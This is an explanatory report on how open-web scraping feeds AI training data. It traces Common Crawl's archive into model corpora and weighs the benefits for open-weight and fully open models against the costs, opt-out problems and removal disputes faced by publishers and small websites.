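# Scraping the open web for AI training: what open-weight models gain and what websites lose

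## How web pages become training data

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text, most of it from the open web. Developers gather this text with crawlers, or scrapers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically and in bulk. Some developers run their own crawlers, while many download the free archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the public web since 2007.

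Scraping the web for AI training can both help open models and hurt websites. A university group that could never afford its own crawl can train a model on Common Crawl's archive, while the site that supplied the pages pays for the server that delivered them and may get no visitors in return. Whether the net effect is good depends on whose gains and losses count and on what would happen without the crawling. If Common Crawl stopped, the largest companies could still crawl for themselves, so sites might still bear much of the burden while small developers lost their main source of text.

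Several groups have a stake in web scraping. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable models and run their own crawlers. Open-weight developers such as Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models. Fully open projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, also publish their training data and code. Common Crawl copies web pages and gives the copies to anyone who wants them, including AI developers. Publishers, from newspapers to recipe blogs, need readers to earn money from advertising and subscriptions. Volunteer-run sites and archives, such as Wikipedia and open research repositories, maintain a knowledge commons, or information that anyone may use and many people look after.

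### From a page to a model's weights

Common Crawl knows of far more web addresses than it can visit, so it gives priority mainly to hosts (roughly, individual websites) with high harmonic centrality, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a paper from the Common Crawl Foundation. A host's harmonic centrality rises as fewer links separate it from the rest of the web.

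When the rose guide's turn comes, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, sends the site's server much the same request that a browser would, including a line of text that identifies the crawler. The server finds or assembles the page and returns it, which uses some processor time and bandwidth, as it would for any visitor. Common Crawl (2024) states that CCBot stays off pages that a site disallows, never logs in, does not bypass paywalls and requests pages at a measured pace.

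CCBot then saves the server's response in a WARC archive file. At the end of 2024, Common Crawl said its archive held 10 petabytes and more than 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Anyone can now read the guide from the archive without visiting the gardening site. Users can also download only the parts of the archive they need. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a small Turkish language-model project, describes looking up the Turkish records in each monthly index and downloading only those sections of the archive files.

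A stored page is still mostly code, menus and cookie notices, so the next step is to extract the main text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that models trained on text from either of two specialised extraction tools had a combined benchmark score at least 2.5 points higher than models trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

After extracting the text, developers filter out unwanted material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of this step, covering 104 Common Crawl releases from mid-2013 to late 2024.

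| Stage in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the archive | 252.6 |
| After filters for length, symbols, repetition, boilerplate, language and banned addresses | 38.7 |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.7 |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 |
| After removal of long passages that recur across documents | 9.7 |

Olmo 3's filtering kept about one document in 26. The length rules alone removed 40 percent of the pool, and the whole filtering step cost roughly $11,300 in rented computing. Olmo 3 keeps only English, which Common Crawl estimates makes up around 43 percent of its content, so much of the discarded material must be ordinary text in other languages, including text that a Turkish project would want.

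Removing duplicates is the other large cut. The Olmo 3 team found most of the exact copies in its pool only when it compared releases with one another, as would be expected if CCBot fetches unchanged pages again in later crawls. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, through exact matching alone. Developers remove copies because repetition makes a model more likely to memorise passages and leaves less room for varied text. Datasets with different names also overlap. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined Dolma 3 CC, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, which all derive from Common Crawl, and deduplication across its whole pool removed 11.6 percent of the text, mostly between those three.

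So sites serve many pages that no English-language model will ever learn from. Some of that waste looks avoidable. Ostendorff found that how deeply Common Crawl covered a host had almost no correlation with how useful quality filters rated its pages. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per host and then crawled only the promising hosts in depth collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as one that crawled every host equally. That advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the crawl budget grew. "Quality" here means a classifier's estimate of usefulness for training, so the result is about efficiency for developers, not the worth of a site.

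The remaining text goes into the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and corpora now contain trillions of them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens, with a web portion that went through much the same steps. Olmo 3's cleaned pool holds about 9 trillion tokens, and the team drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. Within each topic of web text, they discarded the 40 percent of documents with the lowest quality scores and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They also gave science and software a larger share of the mix than those topics have on the web. The rose guide might therefore be dropped at this last stage or repeated several times.

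During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each error slightly changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The gardener's guide becomes tiny changes spread across those numbers. The model uses all its weights for every answer, and nobody can isolate one site's contribution and remove it. This problem was one of the central concerns at a 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies, summarised in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026). If the gardener changes their mind after training, the developer can leave the guide out of the next model, but the current one stays as it is.

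### Training crawlers, search crawlers and assistant fetches

AI companies request web pages for several reasons, and most disputes about scraping are about which kind of request causes harm. A training crawler collects text for a future corpus. A search crawler indexes pages so that a search engine can find them later. An assistant fetch opens a page in real time to answer a chatbot user's question. OpenAI and Anthropic each use separate names for these three kinds of request, so that websites can treat them differently.

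| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the site may get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | No link and no visitor |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | A place in search results |
| Assistant fetch | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perhaps a citation, perhaps a click |

The burden on websites also differs. Training and search crawlers request pages in bulk and on their own schedule, whereas a fetch for a user is typically a single request, as Google notes of its own fetchers. But that request can replace a visit to the site. If a chatbot's answer tells someone when to prune, they have no need to open the gardener's guide.

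The companies also differ on whether all their bots follow a site's stated rules. Anthropic commits all three of its bots to following them. OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates its requests. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar policy.

In practice, crawling for search and crawling for training overlap. OpenAI may use one crawl for both if a site allows both of its bots. Google-Extended lets a site keep its pages from being used to improve the Gemini models, but Google still fetches the pages with its ordinary crawlers. The control has no effect on Google Search, so it doesn't cover the AI-written answers that now appear in search results. A separate control works for whole domains. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* connects it with British competition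 law, and the legal obligations behind it took effect on 3 December 2026.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 percent of web domains, classifies 51.8 percent of crawling as training, 36.6 percent as mixed use and 8.6 percent as search, according to figures reproduced in *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots and defined these categories itself. Still, if more than a third of crawling serves several purposes at once, a site cannot always refuse one use and allow another.

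CCBot is hard to classify because it collects pages for an archive, not directly for training a model or running a search engine. Linguists, web historians and AI developers all use the archive, and Common Crawl does not control which of them opens a given file.

### Open weights and open data

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and developers differ in how much they release. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights private, from open-weight and fully open ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 or DeepSeek R1, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. A fully open model also comes with its data and code. The Olmo 3 release, for example, includes the exact mix of training tokens, the larger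 pool it was drawn from, the data-cleaning tools and checkpoints saved during training.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run, alter and measure its weights, but the weights contain no list of training sources. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or around 850 tokens per parameter, so each parameter carries the influence of a great many documents. Models occasionally reproduce a passage word for word, which shows that the text was in the training data but reveals almost nothing about the rest of the corpus.

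The gardener could search Olmo 3's published corpus for the rose guide. With DeepSeek R1, they would have to rely on what the company disclosed, and could not tell from the weights whether the text came from Common Crawl, the company's own crawler or a licence. Outsiders can therefore directly check claims about how much open models depend on open crawling only for the few fully open models. Ettinger and colleagues point out that hidden training data may also contain test questions later used to judge the model, in which case a high score is weak evidence of its ability.

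### robots.txt and the exchange of crawling for visitors

Sites have had a way to turn crawlers away since long before language models. In 1994 Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, came up with a plain text file of rules for crawlers after automated visitors had overwhelmed his site, as Gary Illyes of Google recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted the idea, and robots.txt worked as an informal convention until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309. A simple file looks like this:

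```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler follows the group of rules that names it. If there is none, it follows the group with the asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. This file therefore bars GPTBot from the whole site, while CCBot, which it does not mention, may take everything except the drafts. An owner who wrote it to keep their pages out of AI models would have blocked OpenAI's training crawler but not CCBot, which collects pages for an archive that any developer can train on. If a site has no robots.txt, a crawler may fetch anything it finds there.

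*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." A crawler that ignores a site's robots.txt file or gives a false name still gets the page unless the server blocks it by other means. The file only lets an owner allow or disallow a named crawler on a given path, so the owner cannot permit indexing but refuse training if the same crawler does both. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) adds that owners cannot use it to state a price or verify a crawler's identity. Someone who writes on a large platform usually has no control over its robots.txt, and a copy of their text on another site falls under that site's rules.

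Robots.txt has become the usual way for a site to opt out of having its pages used for AI training, though *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the four companies now support a shared signal for that purpose. Opt-outs mostly apply to future material, and Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot this way. Common Crawl argues against removing pages from its archive and wants developers to apply opt-outs when they train, which would leave it to whoever downloads the archive to honor them.

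This weak instrument was good enough for most of its history because site owners generally wanted crawlers to come. Search engines read their pages for free and sent back readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. Cloudflare's Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, describe this as a deal that held for 30 years. No contract or protocol recorded it. It held because both sides gained, and an owner who felt cheated could disallow the crawler and lose only the traffic it brought.

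Training does not fit the bargain, because a model's weights contain no links back to the sources of its training text. Participants at the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan summarise said that some publishers regard AI as hostile because it can draw readers away from the pages it was trained on. They also expected search engines and other long-standing users of crawls to suffer when sites respond by blocking multi-purpose crawlers. Lee and Becker see small sites in the worst position because little-known sites need search engines most, and if one crawler collects pages for both search and training, a site can't refuse training without also leaving the search index.

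## The case for open crawling

Supporters of open crawling include Common Crawl, developers of open models, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), and Mike Masnick, who runs the technology news site Techdirt. They disagree about some remedies, but most worry that rules aimed at a few rich AI companies will mainly hurt everyone else who relies on the open web.

### One crawl that everyone can use

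Crawling billions of pages takes money and staff that few organisations have. Common Crawl originally aimed to give everyone the kind of web data that usually only companies like Google could collect, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. Its latest crawl took two weeks and contains 2.2 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

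For some developers, an archive like this is the only practical source of text. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed people behind several European projects for *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, including OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for the EU's official languages. The consortium has no budget for crawling or licensing, so it depends on existing crawls from Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and smaller projects. Most of its languages need another 100 billion words each, which it gets by machine-translating a dataset derived from Common Crawl.

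The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) relied on the archive almost as heavily when it began work on Olmo. About 84 percent of the 3.1 trillion tokens in its first corpus came from Common Crawl, either directly or through an older dataset built from it, according to figures in AI2's *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023).

A shared archive should also spare websites some traffic, because a hundred developers can download the same copy of the rose guide without sending a request to the gardener's server. Developers still have to clean what they download. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that HPLT, another European project, had a €6 million budget for cleaning and deduplicating Common Crawl data. It produced 50 terabytes of text in 200 languages, but it is unclear whether European law allows the project to share this text, so other teams may have to pay for the same work.

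### Facts, patterns and copyright

Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, but anyone may use the underlying facts and ideas. A reader of the rose guide can learn when to prune and tell a neighbour. Common Crawl argues that the same freedom should extend to reading by machine, so that the right to read a page includes a right to mine it for facts and patterns. On this view, the copy a crawler makes is only a step towards a use that copyright does not cover. Common Crawl accepts that copyright may still apply if a model's output repeats protected wording. EFF holds that nobody should need "a permission slip to read a webpage", whether they read it themselves or with software.

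In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) extends the argument to finished models, which he considers neither copies nor derivative works of their training data. AI2 adds that developers strip out layout, split long documents and sometimes change the reading order, so nobody would read a training corpus instead of the original pages.

Although nobody reads the training corpus, people read a model's answers instead of the original pages, and models occasionally repeat passages word for word. AI2 itself recommended that US copyright law take more account of the harm that a model's outputs could do to copyright owners. The copyright argument also doesn't address the cost of serving pages. A gardener who publishes a pruning guide may not own the facts in it, but still pays for bandwidth each time a crawler requests it.

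### Who can afford permission

If developers needed permission for every page, they would have to find and bargain with an enormous number of owners. AI2 told the US Copyright Office that it could not possibly identify everyone who wrote the 5 billion documents in its corpus. EFF argues that a licensing rule would therefore leave AI development to companies that already own a lot of content or can afford to buy access to it. OpenAI has made deals with Reddit, The Guardian and News Corp, according to ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025). The News Corp deal reportedly costs $250 million over five years, and ProMarket argues that agreements of this size keep poorer rivals away from the best data.

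Owners can also block competitors by using a right to refuse. EFF's main example is Ross Intelligence, a startup that wanted to train a legal research tool on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. Westlaw refused to license them and sued, and the lawsuit drove Ross out of business. But Ross wanted to use Westlaw's own editorial work to compete with it, so the case is weak evidence of how millions of unrelated sites would treat a general-purpose model.

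Opt-outs add to developers' costs even when the data is free. EU law lets anyone mine text that they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right, and most of the crawl-based projects that Drabczyk and Tarkowski studied respect these opt-outs. Owners record them in robots.txt files, in terms of use and on individual documents, sometimes inconsistently. One interviewee said that filtering for written opt-outs would take a significant part of the whole project's computing budget. A frontier company could cover that expense far more easily.

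EFF and Masnick also doubt that licence fees would reach writers. EFF points to music streaming, where Google reportedly paid one label more than $400 million, while labels often failed to share such payments with artists. Masnick, in Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), thinks even his site's 80,000 articles are worth very little to a model that learns from billions of documents.

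Masnick's estimate is in tension with EFF's claim that licensing enough text would be prohibitively expensive. If most pages are worth almost nothing, developers might be able to afford the text, and the main obstacle would be finding and paying so many owners. Standard licensing terms could make that easier.

A few small developers already do without general web crawls. GPT-NL, a Dutch project, trained on public-domain and licensed text and shares revenue with the publishers that contributed, but it charges businesses to use the model, partly to fund further development. Pleias, a French company, trains only on openly licensed text and releases its models openly, but accepts that they may be less capable than proprietary ones. A permission rule would leave many small developers with less text or with a model they have to sell, though it would probably not eliminate them.

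### Walls that stop everyone else

Many people who don't train models also need automated access to websites. EFF notes that journalists, researchers and watchdog groups use scraping to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and that the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old versions of websites. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) warns that resistance to AI crawlers could also damage this kind of public-interest collection and concentrate power among the few companies that can buy or commission data.

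Masnick, who runs a publication, makes the same case in a September 2025 article. He expects large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta to pay for access to restricted sites, while researchers and small businesses are shut out. Reddit, for instance, said it would block the Internet Archive because it worried that AI companies were getting its users' posts there instead of paying for them.

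Masnick thinks it reasonable for a site to block crawlers that collect training text in bulk. He objects when sites also block software that opens one page at a user's request, because he thinks a person who points a browsing tool at an open website should be able to read it. The AI tool he uses to check his drafts against his sources won't open stories from The New York Times and NBC News, he guesses because of publishers' lawsuits. He also criticised Cloudflare, on the same principle, for complaining that Perplexity could describe test pages whose robots.txt files barred all bots.

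Masnick's example of checking a draft favours his argument because he has already used the articles as sources. But someone who asks a chatbot for the same news may never visit the publisher. Masnick also fears that sites will block software that reads pages to visually impaired people, but he gives no example of a site doing so.

A judge dismissed Google's lawsuit against companies that scrape its search results, but left Google free to refile. Masnick (2026) accuses Google, which built its own business on scraping the web, of trying to stop others from doing the same.

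EFF worries that technical standards could make it easier to restrict access to websites. In June 2026 it objected to proposals from two working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardised robots.txt. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains that one of them, the AI Preferences group, wants to give publishers an easier way to say how AI models should use their content. EFF warns that some countries could make these preferences legally binding, which would give site owners a veto over lawful uses.

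The other group, Web Bot Auth, is working on ways for bots to prove their identity cryptographically. EFF welcomes its aim of protecting sites from overly aggressive bots. But a site that can verify every bot can admit only those on an approved list and charge operators to be on it, which would exclude researchers, archivists and startups that cannot pay.

The harm these standards do would depend on how sites used them. The same check that lets a site charge newcomers would also let it admit the real CCBot and turn away impostors. A preference about AI training would not by itself block a historian's crawler. Common Crawl has chosen to help write the AI Preferences standard. In *Q2 2026 Update*, its executive director, Rich Skrenta (2026), describes it as an active participant in those discussions.

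### Separating collection from use

In its 2024 submission to a British government consultation, Common Crawl also proposed that the law protect the point of ingestion, where someone collects and archives a publicly accessible page. To give owners some control over AI, opt-outs and fees would apply, but only at the point of application, where someone uses the page, for example to train a model.

Suppose the gardener allows CCBot but refuses AI training. Under this proposal, Common Crawl could keep the rose guide in its archive, where a historian could study it, but a company training a chatbot would have to leave it out. By the same principle, Common Crawl could keep a news story that was free when CCBot collected it and later went behind a paywall. Publishers disagree, and Press Gazette reports that they have sent Common Crawl a legal notice over its collection of their work.

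Common Crawl took a small step towards this system in September 2025, when it began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received. It did so because many people who use the archive did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). Developers can now see from the list which owners object, but they can still ignore it.

The proposal could be hardest on the small developers the archive is supposed to help. If the archive keeps everything, each team has to do its own filtering, which threatened to use up one European project's computing budget. OpenEuroLLM's filtering is easier partly because CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, already obeys robots.txt when it collects pages. Common Crawl honours opt-outs at this stage but does not want the law to require it.

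Common Crawl wants fees to apply to AI uses that make money, which would spare a university that gives its model away. But a company could then download the model and sell a service based on it, and the proposal doesn't settle whether the university or the company would owe the owners of the scraped websites.

### Strained servers and publishers' income

Supporters of open crawling accept much of the complaint against AI crawlers. EFF acknowledges that bots can slow websites down or knock them offline, that some owners cannot afford better servers, and that AI answers are likely to disrupt publishers who depend on visits. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to a critical article in The Atlantic, recognises that publishers face "real challenges" in staying both open and commercially viable. Masnick goes further in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet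 Archive*, calling publishers' anger about unpaid use legitimate and admitting he has no clean answer.

EFF and Masnick disagree with publishers mostly about the remedy. EFF wants stronger antitrust, privacy and labour laws instead of broader copyright, and Masnick suggests better attribution or new ways of paying creators. Antitrust enforcement might weaken a large company's hold on the market, but it would not pay the gardener's hosting bill. Masnick's suggestions might, but he does not explain how they would work.

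### Who gains most from a free archive

The largest companies can also use Common Crawl's archive for free. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that refined versions of the archive made up more than 80 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all the world's large language models. The archive therefore promotes competition only if losing it would hurt open developers more than the largest companies.

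*Google's AI advantage*, from Cloudflare, compares how many different pages crawlers reached on a sample of Cloudflare's network over two months. According to figures in PPC Land, Googlebot reached 1.76 times as many as OpenAI's GPTBot and 714 times as many as Common Crawl's CCBot, so GPTBot reached about 400 times as many as CCBot. Some of that gap may come from sites that block CCBot. Even so, OpenAI and Google could replace Common Crawl with their own crawlers, whereas OpenEuroLLM has no budget to do so.

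The same numbers show that the archive does little to put small developers on equal terms. Companies that can reach hundreds of times as many pages keep a large advantage, and they have the computing power and customers to earn more from the text that everyone can use.

Some open-weight developers are large companies. Meta, which released Llama's weights, has a crawler that reached about a third as many pages as Googlebot, so the company could probably keep training without Common Crawl. The competition argument is therefore much stronger for universities, public consortia and fully open projects such as Olmo than for large companies that release their weights.

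This argument also supports a shared archive better than it supports unrestricted crawling, because the companies with the biggest crawlers would still collect the most if every company could crawl freely. A law could protect Common Crawl's right to collect pages and charge companies that train commercial products on them, as Common Crawl suggested.

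## The case that scraping harms websites

News publishers lead the public case against scraping because they have trade associations, lawyers and articles that cost money to report. They object that developers copy pages without consent or payment, that people then use AI products instead of visiting the sites, that owners pay to serve crawlers that bring them nothing, and that owners who don't want to be scraped have to opt out. Much of this would apply equally to a gardener who publishes a rose guide. The complaints apply differently to Common Crawl's open archive, AI companies' own training crawlers, and products that answer questions from live pages.

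### Copying without consent or pay

In June 2026 the owners of nearly 400 local and regional newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft. In Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), they accuse the companies of "systematic and willful theft" of hundreds of thousands of articles. The newspapers still have their articles, so they mainly lose the chance to sell a licence. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for newspapers and magazines, makes this economic argument in its *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026). Its members depend on income from their content, and a developer that can download years of a newspaper for free has little reason to pay for it. Some developers do pay, as News Corp's deal with OpenAI suggests, though part of that price may be for new articles or for avoiding a lawsuit.

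Copyright does not fully cover the economic harm that publishers complain about. A local paper pays a reporter to gather facts at a council meeting, but a model that describes the vote in new words may take nothing that copyright protects. Publishers therefore also challenge the copies that developers make when they collect text and train on it, which exist whether or not the model's answers repeat the text.

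This complaint applies to Common Crawl as much as to OpenAI, since Common Crawl copies pages and gives the copies to everyone. It doesn't sell them, which may matter to a court, but the publisher earns nothing either way.

### Answers that replace the visit

News/Media Alliance also argues that AI products compete directly with the articles behind them. That argument is strongest against products that fetch current pages. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items, according to Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026). CNN alleges that Perplexity copies its content into a search index and feeds it to language models when users ask questions. A user could then get CNN's reporting without opening CNN's site.

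A model trained on CNN's pages last year cannot report today's news by itself, so search crawlers and assistant fetches probably threaten more visits to news sites than training does. A gardener's guide to pruning roses is different because the advice hardly ages, and a model trained on it once could answer the same question for years. Cloudflare counted 38,000 pages crawled by Anthropic for each visitor it referred in July 2025 (cited in PPC Land, 2026). That ratio shows how little traffic sites get back, but it doesn't measure how many readers they have lost.

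Common Crawl has no chatbot, so it affects visits to websites only through what others build with its data. One post on its blog tells businesses that their content needs to be in training data because customers now look for them through AI assistants. That may be good advice for a shop, which profits if a chatbot recommends its products. But a newspaper makes its money from people reading its articles, so a mention that brings no reader is worth much less to it.

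### Server costs for sites that gain nothing

Website owners pay to serve crawlers just as they pay to serve readers, but crawlers bring in no advertising or subscription revenue. A large publisher can absorb some of that expense. A gardener who runs a small site may have a cheap hosting plan and nobody on hand when the site slows down.

According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler, CCBot, limits the load on servers by waiting a few seconds between requests to a site, slowing down when the server returns errors and generally collecting only a sample of a site's pages. Owners can slow it further with a line in robots.txt. Since many developers also share Common Crawl's copy, the complaint about server costs applies mostly to commercial crawlers, especially those that fetch the same pages repeatedly or ignore requests to slow down.

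A website owner may still have trouble telling crawlers apart. Common Crawl warns on its *CCBot* page that other crawlers falsely use that name, and explains how to check a visitor's network address against the real crawler's. To know whom to complain to, the owner would have to find the server's logs, understand them and run this check.

### Who should have to act

Digital Content Next, which represents large digital publishers in the United States, objects on principle that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime." Someone who wants to reprint a photograph normally asks the photographer, who doesn't have to publish a list of people who may not use it. Under an opt-out system, a crawler's operator assumes it has permission unless a site's owner objects, even though the owner may never have heard of CCBot.

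Even owners who know about robots.txt must learn each crawler's name, add it to the file before the crawler arrives and do the same again when a new company appears. Some publishers have a trade association to compile a list of sites to opt out, but the gardener doesn't. News/Media Alliance attached a long list of websites to its letter so that Common Crawl would add them to its opt-out registry, a public list of legal requests. The list includes CNN, small-town weeklies, recipe sites and the fan encyclopedias on Fandom. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Alliance's entry in the registry now covers more than 900 news websites.

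Common Crawl replies that it honours robots.txt. It encourages publishers to use the file and promises to keep processing legal requests. News/Media Alliance calls this inadequate. Common Crawl's registry of sites is one of 27 items at the bottom of its home page, and it has no instruction to developers to leave out the listed sites. The Alliance also wants to know how often CCBot rechecks robots.txt, because Common Crawl promises to do so only "periodically".

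A strict rule of asking first would have drawbacks that are missing from the publishers' slogan. Most owners of small sites would never answer a request, so an archive that waited for replies would lose much of the web. Search engines also rely on opt-outs, which publishers largely accepted because search engines sent them readers. A rule that permission must always come first should apply to search too. If the rule covers only uses that give publishers nothing in return, the objection is as much about what publishers receive as about consent.

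The slogan also doesn't settle the legal question. American copyright law normally requires permission, but fair use allows some copying without it. If training is fair use, developers don't need permission even from owners who have opted out. If it isn't, an owner's failure to opt out doesn't count as permission. The EU's text-mining rule, by contrast, gives opt-outs legal force.

### What The Atlantic found in the archive

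On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation of Common Crawl by Alex Reisner. According to a summary by PPC Land, he found millions of articles from publications that charge for access, including The Economist, The New York Times and The Atlantic itself. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor's browser, along with code that checks whether the visitor subscribes. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, saves the text without running the code, so it did not need a password to collect the articles.

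Common Crawl replied the same day that it never logs in, does not go "behind paywalls" and uses no method designed to evade restrictions. If Reisner described the mechanism correctly, much of this can be true, because the server sends the article to any program that requests it. But a publisher that asks readers to subscribe has made its wishes fairly clear, and few people would guess from the reply that the archive contains millions of articles from such publishers. These publishers could keep their articles from CCBot with a robots.txt rule or by withholding the text until a subscriber logs in, though the second might also hide articles from search engines. PPC Land therefore goes too far in concluding that they have no effective technical defence.

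Reisner's findings about how Common Crawl handled removal requests were more damaging. In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and that November a spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. A year after the Times, the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the group that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed." Other publishers heard that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete.

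Reisner examined the archive and found large quantities of these publishers' articles still there. The storage system's logs showed no change to any content file since 2016. Common Crawl's search page reported "no captures" of nytimes.com for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. It gave the same false result for more than 1,000 other domains in several crawls. At least one publisher concluded from the search page that its articles were gone.

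Common Crawl denies lying. It says that it cannot edit its WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl instead filters the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public tools. It also says that it built the index for searching, not for confirming removals, and that it had always been open about how slow and incomplete the removal process was.

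That reply explains most of Reisner's evidence but doesn't rebut it. If nobody can edit the files, the old articles are still in them, and the lawyer's 50 percent must refer to something other than deletion. With the addresses hidden, a project that finds its pages through the index, as the Turkish team did, would probably miss those articles, but a developer who downloads whole archive files would still get them all.

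Common Crawl's inability to edit its files also seems to be partly a choice. It could write new files without the disputed pages and withdraw the old ones, though this would mean reprocessing a vast archive and could break references in other people's research. News/Media Alliance points out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time. Digital Content Next says Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was following removal instructions, then blamed the cost of technical problems for not following them.

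However, Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy foundation, said on the day of the investigation that Common Crawl had removed 2 million news articles. The claim is consistent with Reisner's logs only if Common Crawl deleted the articles after he checked or if "removed" again meant hidden.

### Why an opt-out leaves old copies behind

If the gardener blocks CCBot tomorrow, the next crawl will skip the rose guide, but earlier crawls will still contain it. If the guide passed developers' filters, it will also be in datasets such as C4, which Google made from Common Crawl, and in the copies people have downloaded.

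So many copies exist that they are very hard to recall. Developers have made more than 50 filtered datasets from the archive, and users have downloaded them tens of millions of times, according to PPC Land. Rights Alliance, the Danish group, counted almost 200,000 downloads of C4 in two months from Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. One team may download a dataset many times, so the number of developers with a copy is unclear. Nobody has a list of everyone who holds one, and Rights Alliance continues to search for its members' articles in other training datasets.

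The registry is Common Crawl's only measure that could affect old copies, because willing developers can use it to delete listed sites from data they already have. But it works by web address, so it would miss an article that another site reposted.

### The publishers' letters of 2026

On 29 April 2026 News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of its members, some of whom said they had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. It demanded that Common Crawl delete content promptly on request, state publicly that it doesn't own the pages and cannot authorise their use, ban AI uses in its terms, and warn on the registry that unauthorised use would breach those terms. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, urged Common Crawl to act like "the good actor they claim to be".

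The Alliance also disputes Common Crawl's claim to be a neutral public resource. It calculates that data brokers, along with companies and foundations close to generative AI, gave over 60 percent of Common Crawl's donations in 2024, and that more than half of that money came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation. Before the letter, Common Crawl had said that donations from AI companies covered a small fraction of its operating needs and gave donors no control. The two statements cover different groups of donors and measure their donations against different totals, so both could be accurate if Common Crawl paid most of its costs from sources other than that year's donations. Neither statement shows whether the money influenced Common Crawl's decisions on removal.

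Common Crawl's terms also make users responsible for legal claims arising from their AI systems. The Alliance takes this as a tacit admission that such uses are unlawful. The clause is weak evidence of that, since organisations often protect themselves against claims they expect to defeat, but it shows that Common Crawl foresaw AI training and chose to allow it.

Digital Content Next followed with a cease-and-desist letter, which Tobitt reported on 9 June. The group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting, keeping and sharing its members' protected content and delete what it already had. The group's lawyers are also considering a claim that Common Crawl misled publishers about removing their content. That claim would depend on what Common Crawl told publishers, whether it was true and probably whether they relied on it, not on whether AI training is fair use.

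Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, declined to comment on that letter. He had already told The Atlantic that publishers who did not want their content on the internet should not have put it there. Nothing in the titles and summaries on Common Crawl's blog suggests a reply to either letter. Common Crawl has released a new crawl every month since, most recently in November 2026.

### What an open archive can control

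The Alliance demands a ban on AI uses that would cover the whole archive, not just its members' pages. The ban would forbid OpenEuroLLM and Olmo to use even the pages of owners who don't mind, while OpenAI and Google could keep crawling for themselves.

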